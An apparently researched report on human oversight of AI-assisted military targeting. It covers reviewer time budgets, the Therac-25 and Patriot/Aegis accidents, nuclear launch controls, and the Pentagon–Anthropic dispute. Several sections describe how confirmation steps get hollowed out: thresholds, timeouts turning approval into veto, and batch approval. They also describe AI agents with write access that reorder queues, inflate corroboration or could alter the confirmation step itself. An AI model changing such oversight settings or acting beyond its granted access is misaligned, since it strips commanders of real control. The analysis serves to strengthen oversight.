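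When a person approves strikes within an area for a set period, the facts that justified the approval can change before the period ends, as when the tanks scattered before the drone swarm arrived. The software can reduce this danger by recording the area's boundary, the end time, the type of target and the maximum number of strikes, and by cancelling the approval once the operation goes outside any of these limits. It cannot respond to refugees who enter the area if no sensor detects them.

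*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers AI programs that send emails or make purchases, recommends asking for approval when an action is irreversible, affects other people, costs a lot or is new, and asking for clarification when the user's intent is unclear. A strike is irreversible and affects other people, so it needs its own approval. Opening an image or re-sorting a list does not, and a prompt for either would waste attention the officer needs for the strike.

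### A time budget

The time available for each approval follows from simple arithmetic:

seconds per nomination = reviewers × working seconds per reviewer ÷ nominations

A hypothetical headquarters has ten reviewers who each work eight hours and together receive 1,000 nominations in that time. They can spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each nomination. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the headquarters needs about 21 reviewers (1,000 nominations × 10 minutes ÷ 480 minutes per reviewer).

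Even 288 seconds is optimistic, because it assumes that nobody rests and that nominations arrive evenly. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Invented case | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, eight full hours, 1,000 nominations | 288 |
| Breaks and handovers take two of the eight hours | 216 |
| Two people separately review every nomination | 144 |
| 300 of the nominations arrive within one hour | 120 |

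Approving targets in batches doesn't reduce the review time each target needs. If each needs 288 seconds, a batch of 50 needs four hours, and an officer who approves the batch in five minutes has spent an average of six seconds on each target.

The headquarters could hire more reviewers or accept fewer nominations. With 480 nominations instead of 1,000, the original ten people could spend ten minutes on each. They could also review all 1,000 but divide their time unevenly, with one minute each for 800 apparently easy cases and 20 minutes each for the other 200. This makes sense if the reviewers can tell which cases are easy. But if the software sorts the cases by its own confidence, the mistakes it makes with high confidence will get only one minute of review.

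In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 experts in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on areas where the AI was likely to be weak. Such selective checking is reasonable for grading but not for approving strikes, because the commander has to judge each attack.

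The US Army hopes to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would make the problem much harder. At that rate, a ten-minute check of every decision would occupy about 167 people at once. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, observe that a system which generates targets in very large numbers could pass a formal legal review of its design and still make it hard for its users to comply with the law. A time budget, which requires only three numbers, would expose this difficulty before anyone fielded the system.

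### One reviewer or two

A second reviewer helps if the two people make their mistakes independently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each reviewer mistakenly approves one in ten wrong targets. If both must approve and their errors are independent, only one wrong target in 100 gets through. If the second reviewer follows the first, the figure stays at one in ten. Requiring two approvals also blocks more valid targets, even when the reviewers are independent. If each mistakenly refuses 5 per cent of valid targets, together they refuse almost 10 per cent.

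Designers can keep two reviewers independent by hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has given one, and by sending disagreements to someone else. They should also check whether both reviewers are answering the same question. If an analyst identifies a vehicle and a lawyer assesses the expected harm to civilians, two people have signed the nomination, but only one has checked that the vehicle is a missile launcher.

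### Before or after the recommendation

Most decision-support software shows its recommendation first and then prompts the person to agree or disagree. The alternative is to show the evidence without the recommendation, ask the person what they see, and then reveal the recommendation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a set of techniques that *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes as attempts to prompt more reflection and reduce excessive reliance on AI. Experiments on reliance have measured how often people follow wrong advice.

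The officer with the missile-launcher card would first see an unlabelled image of the vehicle and enter "launcher", "lorry" or "unclear". If the officer's answer differed from the model's label, the card would go back to the analyst. This takes longer, and it makes little sense when the image is so poor that the software's radar analysis is the only real evidence.

An officer who sees an unlabelled vehicle on a target board also knows already that it is supposed to be a target, because everything on the board was proposed by someone or something. Removing this hint would mean adding vehicles that have not been nominated. Reviewing them would take time, and the system would have to ensure that none of them could ever be sent to a weapon as a target.

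### Which evidence and uncertainty to show

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, *Automation*, says users should be able to check both the information that goes into an automated system and the system's settings. They need both because a wrong answer can come from bad data, a bad setting or a faulty algorithm. On a target board, this means access to the images and reports as well as the model's version and confidence threshold.

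The card's confidence score of 94 per cent measures only how likely it is that the system has identified the vehicle correctly. Even if the score is well calibrated, about 60 in every 1,000 vehicles nominated with that score will be something else. The score also does not account for whether people live next door, or for the vehicle having moved since the drone filmed it.

People can misread uncertainty even when they know about it. In one version of the drone simulation, Cummings and Mitchell had the software highlight periods when the participant was likely to be overloaded. Its forecasts for the next five minutes were much more reliable than those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but it shaded both the same way. Participants allowed for the difference when they were calm, but treated all the forecasts as equally likely when they were busy. Those who used this version had the lowest scores in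 the busy session. Cummings and Mitchell attributed this mainly to the participants' many requests to postpone strikes, and thought the conspicuous shading had probably contributed.

A target card should make it obvious when evidence is weak. It could show the age of each image in large type, distinguish two independent reports from two copies of the same report, and list the objects that the model most often confuses with a launcher. It could also show how long the analyst had the images open, to help the officer tell a ten-minute check from a three-second one. Analysts might respond by leaving images open while doing something else, so the figure would be useful evidence of how long they spent checking, but not proof.

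An officer with 288 seconds per nomination can't study a full intelligence file, so the designer has to decide which of these items appear first. The best choices are facts that could stop the strike.

### What happens if nobody answers

An officer who doesn't respond to a request to confirm a target nomination may be thinking, may have gone to another desk or may never have received the request. The software can hold the nomination, cancel it after a set time, pass it to someone else or go ahead without an answer. Holding and cancelling preserve consent, but some targets get away as a result. Passing the nomination on also preserves consent, but the new reviewer may know less about the case and have less time.

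If the system goes ahead when nobody responds, the confirmation step becomes a veto, and the officer may have little time to use it. When four 30-second windows for objecting open at the same moment, the officer has an average of seven and a half seconds for each request. A broken radio link can keep a request from appearing on anyone's screen, so that nobody has a chance to object. Designers can prevent this by requiring a person to acknowledge the request before the countdown begins, although an incoming missile may not leave time for that. Once a weapon is on its way, the officer's ability to intervene depends on the stop controls.

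An approval can also become outdated before it is carried out. If an officer approves a strike at noon and no weapon is available until three o'clock, the software can treat the approval as still valid or ask again. Asking again is safer if the new request shows what has changed since noon. If it shows only the same information as the first request, the officer will probably give the same answer.

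### Whether refusing costs more than approving

Approving and refusing seldom take the same effort. Suppose an officer can approve with one click but must fill in a form to refuse, giving a written reason, and the form notifies a superior. An officer with 40 cards to clear then has a motive to approve that is unrelated to the targets. Assaad and Dorsey insist that people must keep the authority to question or override AI recommendations, particularly when time is short. An officer who needs three minutes to refuse but has only two per case lacks that authority in practice.

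*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) gives a general rule from safety engineering that actions leading to a safe state should be easy and actions that can lead to a hazard should be hard. For a planned strike, refusing is usually the safe action, so it should take one click, and the officer can give the reason later. The rule is less helpful when soldiers are under fire and need the strike, because refusing can then lead to deaths too.

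Making approval harder helps only if the extra effort concerns the target. An "Are you sure?" prompt just adds a click, while asking how many people are visible near the vehicle requires the officer to look at the image, and the software can compare the answer with the analyst's. A button that returns the card to the analyst would also help, since an officer who is unsure may not want to refuse outright. The right amount of effort is hard to guess in advance. In *Automation management strategies*, many pilots reported that overriding their automation was too easy, too difficult or both.

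### How Therac-25 operators learned to press "proceed"

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six known patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

When the machine detected a problem, it stopped with either a "treatment suspend", which required a complete reset, or a "treatment pause", which was supposedly less serious. After a pause, the operator could resume by pressing the P key, for "proceed", up to five times. Pauses were common. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine produced an average of 40 faults involving a low dose rate. The messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain.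 One operator testified that she had become insensitive to them, and that her instructors had described "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose seemed virtually impossible.

In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to continue, as was standard practice. The machine stopped again, and the operator tried three more times before it suspended the treatment. A technician from the manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical single dose is about 200 rads.

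The following March, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed X-ray mode by mistake and quickly corrected it to electron mode. The screen showed the settings as "verified". She switched on the beam, and the machine paused with "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the patient had received far too little radiation. The first burst had already burned him, but she could neither hear nor see him because the intercom was broken and someone had unplugged the video monitor. She pressed P, and the second burst hit him as he was getting up to find help. He died five months later.

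The first burst in Tyler came from a software fault that appeared when an operator edited the settings quickly, and reading the screen more carefully would not have revealed it. The operator's habit of pressing P mattered only afterwards, when it turned a pause that should have protected the patient into another exposure. The investigation shows how such habits form, since the operators had pressed P many times and had seen nothing bad happen, but it can't show how often such habits cause harm.

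Another change made for convenience weakened an earlier safeguard. Operators set some of the treatment values by hand in the treatment room and then typed them again at the console, where the computer compared the two entries. When operators complained that this took too long, the manufacturer let them copy the values by pressing the return key. The software still displayed "verified" for the copied values, although it was now comparing each entry with its own copy.

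The older Therac-20 contained the same software error but injured nobody, because separate protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on in the wrong state. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that the Therac-20 there blew fuses whenever new students started using it, and traced the failures to the unusual ways they edited the settings. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied on software instead of duplicating all of those circuits. This removed a barrier that worked even when the operator was inattentive or the software was wrong.

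After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked the manufacturer to make dose-rate faults suspend the treatment, which would have removed the option to press P. The manufacturer instead reduced the permitted retries from five to three. Leveson and Turner describe the more substantial changes it announced in 1987, which included a hardware circuit that cuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse.

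A target board that prompts officers hundreds of times a day, nearly always about valid targets, trains them in the same way. Fewer and more specific prompts would help, but the Therac-20 suggests that a confirmation step also needs a barrier outside the software that produces the prompts. For example, a separate system could hold the list of protected sites, such as hospitals, and block a strike on any of them even if the officer has confirmed it. Leveson wrote in 2017 that engineers were still replacing hardware backups with software, including in weapons.

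### Nuclear launch

Many of the physical barriers to using nuclear weapons remain. In the United States, only the president can order their use, and no adviser, general or member of Congress has a formal veto. The president proves their identity to a military command centre with codes from a card. The command centre then sends a coded order, which the crews authenticate against codes they keep under lock. In an underground missile launch centre, two officers must then turn their switches together, and a second crew elsewhere must normally do the same before a missile launches.

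The two-person rule applies well beyond the launch. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. This knowledge requirement is more demanding than a second signature on a target card, because a person who does not understand the work cannot serve as one of the two.

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon so that its crew cannot arm it without a code that someone else holds. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies, where foreign troops could have seized them. Some later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Britain's missile submarines have no equivalent lock, so they rely more on the crew's discipline.

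These measures all verify authority. The codes show that the order came from the person entitled to give it, the two-person rule prevents one officer from acting alone, and the lock makes a stolen weapon very hard to use. None of them tests whether the warning of an attack is real or whether the order is lawful and wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major in training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. Its position has some logic because a deterrent is less credible if every crew reconsiders the decision. But the procedure then depends on the judgement of one person, the president, who may have only minutes to decide.

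In conventional targeting, login cards, user roles and recorded signatures serve the same purpose as the nuclear codes, and they too verify only authority. The nuclear locks are still a useful model in one respect, because an update to the planning software cannot open them. By contrast, a confirmation step that is only a setting on a target board can disappear when someone changes that setting.

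Several governments have promised to keep people in nuclear decisions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The guidance attached to National Security Memorandum 25 contained a similar ban for the security agencies. The White House cancelled all of that guidance in June 2026, but a presidential memorandum cannot repeal the authorisation act.

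The wording of these promises matters as much as it does for a target board. The word "informing" in the three allies' commitment extends human control to the warning and analysis that reach a leader, while the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. A president who ordered a launch based on an AI-generated warning that nobody had time to check would comply with the Biden–Xi statement but break the allies' commitment.

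## How software changes what an operator is permitted to do

A change to a targeting system can alter what the software permits an officer to do without altering the officer's formal authority, meaning what orders and regulations allow that person to decide. The officer may see the same card and click an approve button in the same place after someone has changed what the click sets off, which cases reach the screen, or what happens if nobody clicks.

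*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is fielded. Designers do decide early which settings exist, but people keep adjusting them for years afterwards, in at least eight ways. Militaries publish little about how they configure target boards, so most entries below describe how workflow software generally behaves. The first two rows draw on accounts of the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis air-defence systems.

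| Route | Who can usually make the change | What the operator sees | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching modes | The crew, or the headquarters above it | A mode indicator, perhaps away from the track under review | A mode log, if the system keeps one; a spoken order may leave nothing |
| Pre-set engagement rules | A ship's crew under its captain, or the programmers of the classification criteria | A contact that already carries a hostile label | The text of the rule, and perhaps the times when it was active |
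| Thresholds and filters | An administrator or data engineer | More cards or fewer, all in the usual format | A settings log; cases below the threshold may leave no card at all |
| Role and access settings | An account administrator, on a commander's instruction | A missing image or button, or no visible difference | An access log, usually separate from the approvals |
| Defaults and time limits | An administrator | A preselected answer or a countdown | "Approved" or "no objection", even if nobody was at the desk |
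| Batch approval | An administrator allows it, and the officer uses it | One button for many cards | Many approvals with the same time stamp |
| Updates and replaced models | The supplier or the military's software team | Often the same screen with a new version number | Release notes; the card itself may not show the version |
| AI agents that write to the workflow | Whoever grants the agent write access | A card that looks like an analyst's work | An entry under the agent's account, or under the name of the person whose login it uses |

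### How Patriot crews came to use automatic mode

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he calls the system's manual mode semi-automatic and its auto-fire mode automatic.

Patriot's engineers took the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in crowded airspace where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it therefore told crews not to use automatic mode, but the mode stayed in the software.

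In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched on the system's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each interception. The Army was impressed and began to rely on this mode. Hawley warned against doing so in an unpublished paper in 1992 but, by his own account, had no effect. Operators went from approving each interception to only being able to veto it, and this required no software rewrite because the main barrier had been a written instruction.

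### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. On their radar screen, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

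The symbol came from criteria programmed into Patriot's computer long before. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), these were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles on sale around the world, and the descending Tornado matched them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have fitted the known threat from Iraq. The people who chose the criteria had a large part in the decision to fire, though they were far from the battery.

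Other settings and equipment made the mistake harder to catch. All coalition aircraft used unencrypted identification codes, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's encrypted query worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from America, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture. They had also learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it.

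The American investigation cleared the Patriot crew of negligence, found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", and attributed the misidentification to the transponder (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side.

The public accounts leave some doubt about how much the crew decided. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes the loss to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Even if the crew explicitly consented, they were agreeing with a label they had few means of checking.

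### Launcher status and automatic mode in the loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but left the control system in automatic mode. Patriot now had two settings that together determined whether a missile would leave:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
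| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless an operator halts it |

On 2 April, Patriot wrongly reported an incoming ballistic missile near Karbala in central Iraq. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher engaged at once. The interceptors destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

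Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order amounted to an order to fire. In semi-automatic mode, it would have left one more decision to make. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

The left-hand column of the table helps explain how that could happen. While the launchers are on standby, a battery behaves the same in automatic and semi-automatic mode, because it fires in neither. The standby precaution that commanders added after the Tornado incident therefore hid the effect of the mode until someone took the launchers off standby. The precaution gave commanders a second look only if that person remembered both settings.

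US Central Command, which ran the war, described the episode differently in its summary of the investigation. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that two batteries and the command post had each mistaken the jet for a missile. The three crews appeared to confirm the threat, but their judgements were not independent, because each crew's report made the others "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

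The Post wrote that the command post then ordered a launch. The summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is closer to Hawley's account. It states that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two missiles were then fired. It also states that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but does not specify which procedures.

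Hawley also disputes that anyone mistook the jet for a missile. In his account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track in an empty part of the sky, and the interceptor's seeker then searched for a target and found the F/A-18. An Army report described by the Arms Control Association also raised interference as a possible contributing factor. If Hawley is right, more time to study the track would not have helped the crews recognise a friendly aircraft, because the track did not correspond to any aircraft.

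An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true, since the board's recommendation may not have been followed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight engagements succeeded. But the panel found that the "largely automatic" operating protocol suited a heavy missile attack much better than the war that took place. Those nine missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition sorties, and the radars of the 60 Patriot units could have observed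 friendly aircraft millions of times. Even one error per million observations would then have produced several false alarms.

The panel asked for more operator control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It also said that investigators often lacked the data to establish exactly what had failed. If data were lacking for incidents that killed three allied airmen, investigators of an ordinary mistaken nomination will probably have even less, unless the software stores its settings with every decision.

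### Rules that a crew writes in advance

On Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, crews can give permission in advance through doctrine statements, which are if-then rules they write and load themselves. A statement can refer to a contact's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, its answer to a friend-or-foe query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. An invented example is "If an air contact is heading for the ship at more than 600 metres per second, is within 40 kilometres and gives no friendly answer, engage it."

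A captain who activates that statement approves a class of engagements before any of them arises. Wood defends this kind of advance control. Crews write their statements using intelligence about one region and are supposed to revise them when the ship moves to another. If they forget, a rule written for an empty stretch of ocean still applies near a busy air corridor. Several statements can also apply to the same contact, and some officers who have operated Aegis distrust its automatic functions partly because they do not fully understand how the statements interact.

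The Navy therefore normally requires a human decision before launch. It writes this requirement into the statements and backs it with a keyed switch that physically disables the launchers. A software change cannot operate the switch, just as it cannot open the locks on nuclear weapons. The switch could still create the problem the Patriot crews faced, because enabling the launchers may be enough to start an attack if an engagement rule is active and a contact already meets its conditions.

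### Thresholds and filters

A confidence threshold is the minimum score a detection needs before it goes to a person for review. A filter similarly selects detections by other features, such as the type of object or the district it is in. Like a low threshold on a target board, Patriot's broad missile criteria in 2003 let through more real threats and more false ones.

In a hypothetical headquarters, ten reviewers work an eight-hour shift. Their software assigns each vehicle a score for how likely it is to be a missile launcher and nominates every vehicle that scores 0.9 or above, which produces 1,000 nominations per shift. Commanders fear they are missing launchers, so an engineer lowers the threshold to 0.7, and the number of nominations triples to 3,000. Suppose the scores are accurate on average, so that 95 per cent of the vehicles above 0.9 are launchers, as are 80 per cent of those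 between 0.7 and 0.9.

| Per shift | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Time for each | 288 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Real launchers among them | 950 | 2,550 |
| Mistakes among them | 50 | 450 |

Nobody's formal authority has changed. Every reviewer may still open the images and refuse, and every card looks as it did the day before. But reviewers have two thirds less time per case, and the number of wrong targets among the cases has risen ninefold. If reviewers reject nine in ten of the wrong targets, they now approve 45 per shift instead of five. If the shorter time means they reject only eight in ten, they approve 90. The headquarters would need 30 reviewers to restore the old 288 seconds per case.

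The engineer had a reason to use the lower threshold, which shows reviewers 1,600 real launchers that nobody would have had the chance to decide about at 0.9. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks uses the phrase "triage trap" for AI workflows that determine which options a commander sees. Raising a threshold gives officers more time for each case but removes other cases from their review, and these omissions are hard to notice because no card appears for them.

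According to the same commentary, 1,000 strikes a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. This assumes that one person or team handles every decision in turn. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock would have over 14 minutes for each decision. A threshold therefore needs to be set together with the number of reviewers, and anyone allowed to lower the threshold should have to show that there are enough reviewers.

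In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) draw on Israel's reported use of such systems to argue more broadly that decision support does more than assist people. They argue that it increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. The threshold example shows how this can happen unintentionally.

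### Accounts, deadlines and batches

A change in access settings can prevent an officer from seeing the evidence for a strike but still allow the officer to approve it. Suppose an intelligence agency raises the classification of a drone's video feed. The approving officer can no longer open the video, but the officer's screen still shows the label "missile launcher" and a score of 94 per cent, and the approve button still works. If the strike goes wrong, the approval log will show the officer's name. An investigator would have to compare that log with the access settings for the same minute to learn that the officer could not see the video.

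Written orders can also give a role more or less power than the software does. *Battle Orders*, a set of US Navy training slides, advises captains to specify how much latitude their tactical action officer has to release weapons. This officer directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. The same job at the same console may therefore carry different powers on two ships. If the software permits more than the captain's orders do, only the officer's memory of those orders keeps the officer within them. If it permits less, the officer cannot use the authority the captain has delegated when the ship needs it.

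Deadlines take even less work to change. If an administrator edits "after ten minutes, hold" to "after ten minutes, proceed", requests that once needed an officer's consent will go ahead unless an officer vetoes them, and this applies to everyone who uses the board. Shortening the window from ten minutes to two keeps the same form of confirmation but gives officers much less chance to use it. An officer would see a countdown either way and might not remember how long it used to be. A log entry of "no objection" is of little value unless the software also recorded whether the request appeared on a screen and whether anyone opened it.

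Batch settings change how much one click covers. An administrator can raise the maximum from five cards to 50, or have the software tick every card in advance so that the officer has to untick the doubtful ones. Ticking cards in advance in effect replaces approval of each card with a chance to object to it. Batch approval at least leaves an obvious trace, because 50 approvals within the same second cannot be 50 separate reviews.

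### Updates and replaced models

A new model can change the workload even if nobody changes the threshold. Two models may score the same photograph differently, so a threshold of 0.9 can yield 1,000 nominations with the old model and 3,000 with the new one. Officers who have learned over several months how far to trust a score of 94 per cent would have to relearn this. The supplier may install the new model remotely, in which case the contract determines whether anyone in the military has to agree to it first.

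Filipoff writes in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* that frequent upgrades to the conventional software in ships' combat systems can force a navy to retrain its people regularly, and that scripted exercises can hide a decline in their skill. Hawley similarly saw that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when the test departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for.

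Software can also change its behaviour without an update. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud. A US government report, extracts of which appear in the AI Incident Database, traced the failure to a calculation that became less accurate the longer the system ran. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and by then it was looking for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. Its crew had the same authority and controls as on the first day, but the system never displayed a Scud for them to engage. A display of the hours since the last restart might have revealed the problem, which a version number would not have shown.

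### AI agents and the Pentagon's network

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and other software to carry out a task in several steps. An agent that can only read a target board changes what people know. An agent with write access may also create cards, attach reports, merge duplicates, reorder the queue or return a nomination to an analyst. Each of these actions affects what the approving officer can decide.

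The AI tools that the Pentagon announced in June 2026 are for targeting, battle management and decision support. According to Bloomberg News, the network of agents that Cameron Stanley promised is meant to be "interoperable" and to give commanders better information faster. The published statement does not specify whether the agents may write to the targeting workflow, or what a person must do to keep human judgement at the centre of each decision.

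The revised targeting doctrine is somewhat more specific. It says the military must avoid over-reliance on AI output "without human oversight", and it makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area. An agent that moves a target nomination from 40th place to first has set a priority in practice, even if a commander chose the general priorities weeks earlier. An appendix warns that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications".

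The doctrine also expects AI to corroborate each platform's data by comparing it with data from others. This could catch mistakes, but it could also multiply them. For example, one agent might summarise a drone report, a second might find the summary and file it as another report, and a third might raise the confidence score because two reports now agree. The officer would then see a card with two sources, although only one drone had detected the vehicle. The Patriot crews at Karbala became more certain of a false threat in much the same way, as one post's report supported the next.

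In that example, no agent selected a target or approved a strike, so a promise that AI does neither would still be literally true. Agents that only prepare cards on a separate target board would also seem to fall outside the Department of Defense's weapons directive, because the 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

Designers can limit the damage by how they set up the agents' accounts. If every agent has its own login, the board can mark each field that an agent wrote and keep the earlier value beside it. If an agent runs under the login of the analyst who started it, the log will attribute its edits to a person who may never have read them. Agents that handle nominations don't need permission to change thresholds, deadlines, modes or other users' rights, and an agent with that permission could alter the confirmation step itself.

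### What flexibility is for

Armed forces have good reasons to want settings that they can change quickly. The Navy's ship-systems command, NAVSEA, says that Aegis compresses the process from detection to engagement into seconds, with operators selecting the weapon. If dozens of missiles arrive together and somebody must approve each interception, most of the missiles could get through. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, explains that the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis exist for raids that would overwhelm their operators. He adds that both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. A crew can only benefit from this if it knows which mode the system is in.

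Hawley supports highly automated missile defence too, despite the failures he saw. He warns that operators can trust automation too little as well as too much, and that supervising it too closely during a mass attack may prevent it from working as intended. He criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing and giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, chose the opposite setting. It withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots when Hawley wrote in 2017.

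Other restrictions prevent mistaken attacks with fewer drawbacks. An autonomous weapon can be programmed to compare whatever it detects with a library of approved targets and attack nothing outside it. The Navy's CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that released a torpedo, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. An administrator of a target board could similarly raise the threshold around a hospital or switch off batch approval in a city.

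Automation could also help with identification, where people make many of the worst errors. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Work blames the mental overload of commanders who were fighting gunboats at the same time, and thinks better automated data processing might have prevented it. This is a good argument for software that identifies aircraft more reliably, but it does not by itself support letting that software fire, since a correct label would have helped the crew whether or not the software could fire on its own.

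Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped software would check proposed targets against public sources such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person for review. An agent could do this with permission to put nominations on hold but not to move them forward. Its errors would then cause delays and some missed targets, which is usually acceptable for a planned strike on a building.

That arrangement does not suit defence against an incoming missile, where wrongly holding fire can kill the people the battery is defending. Confining automatic fire to one kind of threat, which seems the natural compromise, still relies on the software to identify that threat correctly. The batteries at Karbala were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, and the software had labelled a false track as a ballistic missile. A limit on the hours or airspace for automatic fire would not have depended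 on that label.

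## Limiting what a supplier can change

A military that controls its own thresholds, modes and accounts may still depend on a company for the AI model behind them. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, went to court over how much power a supplier keeps after delivery. The court record describes what Anthropic could and could not do to a model the military was already using.

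### Four powers a supplier may hold

A supplier can limit what a military does with its model through the contract, through training, through updates, or by switching the model off from a distance. An officer at a target board would experience these very differently:

| Power | How it works | What the officer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms on use | The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | Nothing on the screen, though a commander may issue an order to match |
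| Trained refusals | The supplier trains the model to decline certain requests | A refusal, or an answer with something missing |
| Control over updates | The supplier replaces the model with a new one | Often the same screen, with different scores or new refusals |
| Remote disabling | The supplier cuts off the model or the service that runs it | The function stops working |

A contract term alone does not change what the software lets an officer do. If the officer breaks the term, the model still answers, and the legal consequences come later. A refusal or a shutdown immediately changes what the officer can do with the software. An update can also do this if the new model declines requests that the old one accepted.

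A visible refusal is easier to handle than a hidden one, because the officer can ask an analyst to do the work instead. If an officer asks for every missile launcher in a district, the model might leave out those near a border because of something in its training. The officer would see a normal list and have no reason to ask anyone for the rest.

### The two restrictions and the ultimatum

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security users, in March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses".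 Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Both sides therefore publicly rejected the two uses but disagreed over who had the right to rule them out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

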